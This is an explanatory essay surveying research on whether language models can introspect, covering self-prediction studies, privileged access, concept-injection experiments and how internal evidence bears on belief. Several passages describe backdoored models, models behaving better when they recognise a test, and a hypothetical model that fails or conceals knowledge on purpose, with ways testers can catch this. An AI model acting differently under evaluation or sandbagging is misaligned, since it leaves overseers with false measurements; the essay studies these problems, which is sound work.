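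*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) measured how much of a model's description of its own behaviour is specific to that model. The study tested 12 models on nine evaluations. In one, the tester disputes a model's correct answers to exam questions and records how often the model gives them up in each subject. Blandfort and Pawar asked each model to predict its own rates, then compared the predictions with its actual behaviour.

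When the models had only a description of the situation, the correlation between their answers about themselves and their behaviour averaged 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when they saw the exact questions. But the correlation was 0.28 when they were asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead of themselves, and other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better (0.35) than its own answers did.

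This would mean little if all the models behaved alike, since there would be nothing specific to know. To check, Blandfort and Pawar correlated each model's rates with the average of the other models' rates. If r is this correlation and c is the highest correlation a perfect predictor could reach given the noise in the measurements, the share of reliable variation that is specific to the model is 1 − (r/c)². For example, if r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, the share is 0.56. The measured share was about 0.04 for the difficulty of exam subjects and about 0.97 for evaluations of whether agents follow policies. The models saw only the opening of the longer policy tasks, so they may have failed there partly because long interactions are hard to forecast.

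The one consistent effect of asking models about themselves was that they gave rates for harmful behaviours about 15 percentage points lower than they gave for AI agents in general.

But imitation can't explain every success. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour without describing it. Ward reports that models trained to make high-risk decisions could then say that they did so. Some could also tell whether they had a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that only a certain trigger sets off), even when the trigger was absent. General text about AI doesn't show which of these behaviours a particular model has learned.

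An experiment by Plunkett and colleagues (2025) rules out imitation more firmly. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, call it the most carefully controlled positive result of its kind. Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned two models to choose things such as flats and refrigerators on behalf of 100 imaginary people. Each person had random weights for five features, and the models saw 5,000 example choices per person but never the weights. The models' reports of how heavily they weighted each feature correlated with the weights that drove their choices at 0.54 and 0.50, compared with 0.10 and −0.01 for the same models without this training.

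These models have information about themselves that they could not have copied. But an outsider could also estimate the weights from the same 5,000 example choices. Singh and colleagues add that the model may be retrieving a fact about its preferences that was stored during fine-tuning, without monitoring any decision.

There is also evidence that a model can describe a new behaviour after very little internal change. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) produced such self-descriptions with a tiny addition to a model's weights. Adding one fixed vector to its activations reproduced nearly all of the effect. Such a vector might make a model both choose riskier options and describe itself as risk-seeking, without the description depending on the choices.

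A constant push would represent a conditional policy badly. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) cites evidence that self-descriptions get worse when a trigger controls the behaviour. Suppose a model takes risks 90% of the time when a prompt contains a date and 10% of the time otherwise, but predicts 90% in both cases. Its error is 0.8 by the measure of policy awareness defined earlier, even though "I take risks" is a fair description of what it learned.

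### Privileged access

To separate introspection from inference, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, compare a model with a well-informed outsider. A model M1 knows a fact by introspection if it meets two conditions:

- M1 reports the fact correctly when someone asks.
- A stronger model, M2, doesn't report the fact when it has M1's training data and receives the same question.

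This is the criterion of privileged access. It excludes facts that M2 could work out from the training data, so it would probably exclude the weights in Plunkett and colleagues' experiment. Ward, however, counts Betley and colleagues' similar results as evidence of introspection.

In practice, Binder and colleagues gave M2 many examples of M1's behaviour instead of its full training data. They fine-tuned both models to answer questions about what M1 would do, such as what the second character of its output would be if it continued a given sentence. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, and the final test used types of task not in the training examples.

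Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also predicted its own behaviour more accurately than Llama predicted it (49.4% against 36.6%), so the advantage of self-prediction can't be due to one model being better at prediction in general. More examples didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%.

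Llama also learned how likely its different answers were. If a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, it should predict a 70% chance that the second letter of its answer is "a". Training Llama to predict itself reduced its average error on such questions from 23 points to 8.7. GPT-4o's error in predicting Llama was 21.3 points.

Another of their experiments comes close to testing the response condition for policy awareness, which requires an agent's beliefs about its policy to change when the policy does. Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o model that had learned to predict its own behaviour and fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This training changed the model's behaviour but included no questions about it. The model's self-model partly kept up with the change. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched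 the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%.

The advantage had limits. Models predicted features of their long outputs, such as the main character's name in a story, no better than always guessing the most common answer would. They also had no advantage in predicting whether they would abandon an answer when asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's behavior correctly 76.5% of the time.

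One possible explanation for how a model predicts its own answers is self-simulation, in which it internally computes the answer it would give and then extracts the requested feature. For example, if asked for the second letter of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount", it might compute "Fuji" and answer "u". A whole story would be too long to compute this way.

### Objections to the comparison with another model

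GPT-4o is a poor stand-in for an observer who knows everything about Llama except its internal states, because the two models differ in many ways. Llama might predict its own behavior better than GPT-4o does just because of those differences. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, controlled for this by testing 21 open models, including some that differed only in the random numbers used at the start of training.

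They used pairs of sentences that differ slightly, with one grammatical and the other not. A model's own preference between sentences S₁ and S₂ is

log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

where P is the probability the model gives to producing the sentence. If a model is eight times as likely to produce "The cats sleep" as "The cats sleeps", its preference is log 8, or about 2.1. The researchers then asked each model which sentence was better and calculated a second preference from the probabilities of its possible answers. An introspective model's answers should follow its own probabilities more closely than those of a near-identical model. On the grammar questions, similarity between models explained how well the two preferences matched, and there was no further advantage for a model predicting itself.

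This is consistent with the result for Llama and GPT-4o, because those models also predicted themselves poorly before fine-tuning. But it leaves open whether fine-tuning revealed an ability or created one.

Another problem is how much computation the outsider may use. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) proposes that introspection must be more reliable than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. It responds to a weaker definition by Iulia Comşa and Murray Shanahan, under which a report is introspective if it is accurate and the internal state it describes helped to cause it. Under that definition, a person who learns that they have a fever by reading a thermometer has introspected.

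To compare the definitions, Song and colleagues asked four models to write a sentence and judge whether their temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choice is, was high or low. The models nearly always said "high" after writing a "crazy" sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the actual temperature. When the researchers compared sentences written at high and low temperatures, a model judged its own temperature no better than another model did, and no better than chance.

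The cost criterion may also exclude self-simulation. If a model predicts its answer by internally computing it, an outsider with access to the model could run it on the same question using about as much computation. Binder and colleagues point out that running the model would be simpler. A self-report would be more useful where running the model is impractical, as with a long or dangerous task, but their models failed on long tasks.

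Singh and colleagues object that privileged access isn't enough for introspection. They also require second-order computation, meaning that the model must represent something about its own representations, such as that its answer was a guess. A model that classifies a film review as positive uses its internal states, but nobody would call that introspection. Self-simulation uses internal states in much the same way.

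They also found that some results that appear to show privileged access can be achieved without it. In experiments by other researchers, models learned to predict labels derived from their own internal states. In one experiment with three possible labels, Gemma 3 27B was right 48% of the time, while a simple classifier that saw only two words from each question was right 57% of the time.

### Asking a model whether someone has changed its activations

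An experimenter can create a fact about a model's internal state that isn't in the text. Lindsey did this by concept injection in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), which reports experiments at Anthropic that first appeared in 2025. He recorded a model's activations when it read a request to tell him about a word, such as "bread", and subtracted its average activations for other words. The difference roughly represents the concept. He then added this difference to the model's activations while the model answered a question about whether it detected an "injected thought" and what the thought was about.

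For a report to count as introspective, Lindsey requires it to meet four criteria:

- Accuracy: it describes the internal state correctly.
- Grounding: it would change if the state were different.
- Internality: the model doesn't infer the state by reading its own earlier output.
- Metacognitive representation: the model registers something about the state, such as that it is unusual, and doesn't just put the state into words.

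The last criterion explains why he asked whether the model noticed anything, as well as what it was thinking about. A model with the concept of bread added to its activations may well say "bread", but a tendency to say "bread" doesn't by itself lead to the answer "Yes, I detect an injected thought". To succeed, the model had to report the injection before naming the concept, and then name the concept correctly.

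Claude Opus 4.1 did so about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the publicly released models claimed to detect one. The injections didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to say "yes" to unrelated questions whose answer was "no", so a general tendency to agree doesn't explain the result.

In a related experiment, Lindsey tested whether a model could tell which outputs were its own. He put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the model's activations before that point, the model more often accepted the word as intended. This suggests that the model checks an output against its earlier internal state. It also shows how the check can fail, because the model then accepts a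 word that the experimenter chose as its own.

Other researchers have repeated the injection experiment on open models. The table gives their main results and Lindsey's. The rows for Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B use the best layer for each of the first two measures.

| Study | Model | Detected an injection | Detected and named it | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4.1 | — | About 20% | 0 in 100 trials |
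| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 in 30 trials |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 in 50 trials |
| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | Gemma 3 27B with its tendency to refuse removed | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |

The false alarm rates are less certain than they look. A model with a true rate of 9% would still raise no false alarms in 30 trials about 6% of the time. With no false alarms in 100 trials, a true rate above about 3% is unlikely.

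Lederman and Mahowald (2026) argue in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* that models detect an anomaly when a concept is injected, but don't identify the concept. When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time, and "apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess. If the models had partial access to the injected concept, their wrong guesses should have resembled it. Making the model say the concept word before the question also improved naming more than detection. On this account, the model guesses the concept after detecting the anomaly, and the injection helps it guess correctly by making it more likely to talk about the concept.

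Lederman and Mahowald's controls also weaken the case for detection. At many injection layers, Qwen reported an injection into another model about as often as one into itself. Even with a layer and strength chosen to avoid this, it answered yes in 29% of trials when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and in 16% when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. They still think detection is real at such layers, because Qwen reported injections into itself more often than it answered yes to any of the control questions.

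An injection is also not the only thing that can make a model's internal state unusual. Singh and colleagues added trials in which the prompt insisted that the model was obsessed with some concept but nobody altered its activations. They then let the model choose between an injection, a manipulated prompt and neither. With one wording of the question, Llama 3.1 70B answered as follows:

| What happened | Said "injection" | Said "prompt" | Said "neither" |
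|---|---|---|---|
| Injection | 40% | 38% | 22% |
| Manipulated prompt | 17% | 28% | 55% |
| Neither | 12% | 22% | 66% |

The model was more likely to report an injection when there had been one, so its answers carried some information. But it attributed nearly as many injections to the prompt as it correctly identified. Two other models also failed to distinguish the two kinds of interference. The researchers conclude that earlier successes may show a general sensitivity to anything irregular. They don't rule out that models can introspect, and they accept that training could probably teach a model to tell the two apart.

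### When the model recognises the test

A model may also have the right answer but give a different one because of how it treats the question. For example, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that detection of injections rose from 10.8% to 63.8% after researchers removed the internal direction associated with refusing requests (the refusal result in the table). Training had apparently taught the model to deny having thoughts, which also suppressed correct reports of injections.

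*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) tested how changing only the prompt affected a Qwen model's reports of injections into earlier parts of its context. The model, which has 32 billion parameters, reported 0.3% of injections with the ordinary prompt and 39.9% after reading a document arguing that AI introspection is possible. False alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points, so the document didn't just make the model more likely to say "yes". The model's activations showed signs of detection even when it denied noticing anything. A tester who used only the ordinary prompt would have concluded that the model had almost no ability to detect injections.

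Recognising a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness, can affect answers in a similar way. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, reported that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run.

Researchers often measure evaluation awareness by counting how often a model mentions a test in its written reasoning. This count misses tests that the model recognises but doesn't mention, and it can include mentions that come from general suspicion rather than recognition. A model that mentions tests in 20% of evaluations and 20% of ordinary conversations shows no sign of telling them apart, so a tester needs both rates, just as injection experiments need trials without injections. Asking the model directly is no more reliable, as the reworded SAD questions showed.

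Suppose a model breaks a rule in 30% of ordinary cases but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 2% of tests, the measured rate of rule-breaking is 0.98 × 30% = 29.4%. If it recognises 20.6% of them, the measured rate is about 23.8%. The model seems to have improved by more than five percentage points, although its behaviour in ordinary use is the same.

Recognition can also reverse the result of a self-knowledge test. If the model recognises every test, its measured rate of rule-breaking is 0%. An honest prediction of 30% would then score badly, while the false claim that it never breaks the rule would score perfectly.

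Tests of ability are harder to pass in this way, because a model that wants to pass the courier test still has to work out whose turn it is to choose. But a model can fail on purpose. It could read the rota, work out that the choice is its own, and then pay at random unless the prompt states whose choice it is. Its results would match those of a model that doesn't know which program it is, even though it had used the knowledge the tester was looking for.

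A model that carelessly conceals what it knows can score worse than chance. If it gets only 30 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, it almost certainly knows many of the answers, since guessing would do that badly only about once in 25,000 attempts. A more careful model would aim for 50, the score expected from guessing. The tester could then vary how much the prompt resembles a test while keeping the decision the same, or look for the concealed information in the model's activations.

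### Different processes behind the same decisions

Even a perfect set of behavioural tests would leave a problem. Suppose two systems have policies π₁ and π₂, and

π₁(d | o) = π₂(d | o)

for every decision d and every observation o. Any score that depends only on their decisions has the same distribution for both. This includes the tests that compare what an agent does with what it does when told its situation, since being told something is another observation. One system might look up its answers in a table while the other works out which agent it is.

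The response condition for policy awareness adds information because it also covers what happens when developers retrain a system. But two systems could respond identically to every kind of retraining and still differ internally.

Some processes can be ruled out because they are impractical. A table covering every possible series of 100 yes-or-no observations would need 2¹⁰⁰ entries, far more than any computer could store. A system that handles all of these series correctly must therefore compute its answers, but this doesn't show which computation it uses.

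Functionalists can accept much of this. They define a belief as a state with the right causes and effects, including effects on other internal states, whatever it is made of. If two systems have the same network of causes and effects, either both have the belief or neither does. But functionalism doesn't imply that two systems have the same beliefs whenever they make the same decisions. The lookup table lacks the internal states that normally lead from evidence to action, so many functionalists would deny that it has beliefs.

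Taking Dennett's intentional stance means explaining and predicting what a system does by attributing beliefs and goals to it, which requires less knowledge of its internals. Ward uses the stance to describe AI systems as agents to the extent that they adapt *as if* they had beliefs and goals, and considers this description more plausible when they adapt robustly in many environments. By this standard, a model that pays at the right times under every kind of clue knows which choices are its own, because we can predict what it will do by attributing that knowledge to it. The stance also avoids holding AI systems to a higher standard than people, whose beliefs we usually judge by what they say and do.

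Ward contrasts this with representationalism, on which a system believes something only if it has the right internal representation. Singh and colleagues set a similar requirement for introspection. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the size of an activation passes a threshold. The rule could detect injections reliably, but it might represent only that size, not a change to the system's own state.

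The difference can matter in practice. Suppose that in a test, the rule catches 95% of injections with no false alarms, because nothing else pushes the activations over the threshold. Suppose also that in ordinary use, unusual inputs push them over it in 5% of conversations, and someone tampers with the activations in one conversation in a thousand. Fewer than 2% of the rule's alarms are then correct. A better test could include the unusual inputs, but only if the tester thought of them. Examining the mechanism could reveal the weakness sooner.

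Singh and colleagues suggest looking for three kinds of internal evidence. A state that represents "my processing is abnormal" should respond to various relevant abnormalities. Other parts of the system should use it as information about the system's processing, for example to become more cautious. And researchers should be able to separate what the state represents from the cue that triggers it by testing cases such as large activations without an injection.

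In *Frontiers of Self-Attention and Artificial Consciousness*, Normandale, Afsharnia and colleagues propose a similar test for attention, meaning how a system prioritises information. Researchers would find an internal variable that seems to model the system's own attention, then alter it. If both the system's priorities and its reports about them changed as predicted, the reports would be more than phrases repeated from its training text.

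*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* provides some evidence of this kind. In Gemma 3 27B, one group of internal features responds to injected concepts and suppresses a second group that normally produces the answer "no". Different concepts activate different features in the first group, but these act on a common set in the second, so detection isn't just the result of some concepts pushing the model towards "yes". Before its developers trained it to be an assistant, the model lacked this circuit and reported an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there had been one. In another model, detection without false alarms first appeared after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

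Internal evidence doesn't settle the dispute, because researchers still have to decide what a circuit represents. They could describe this circuit as a monitor of the model's own state or as an elaborate anomaly detector. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct test for second-order computation, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state represent another. They suggest three kinds of evidence, but all three concern what a state responds to and how the system uses it, so a functionalist could accept them too.
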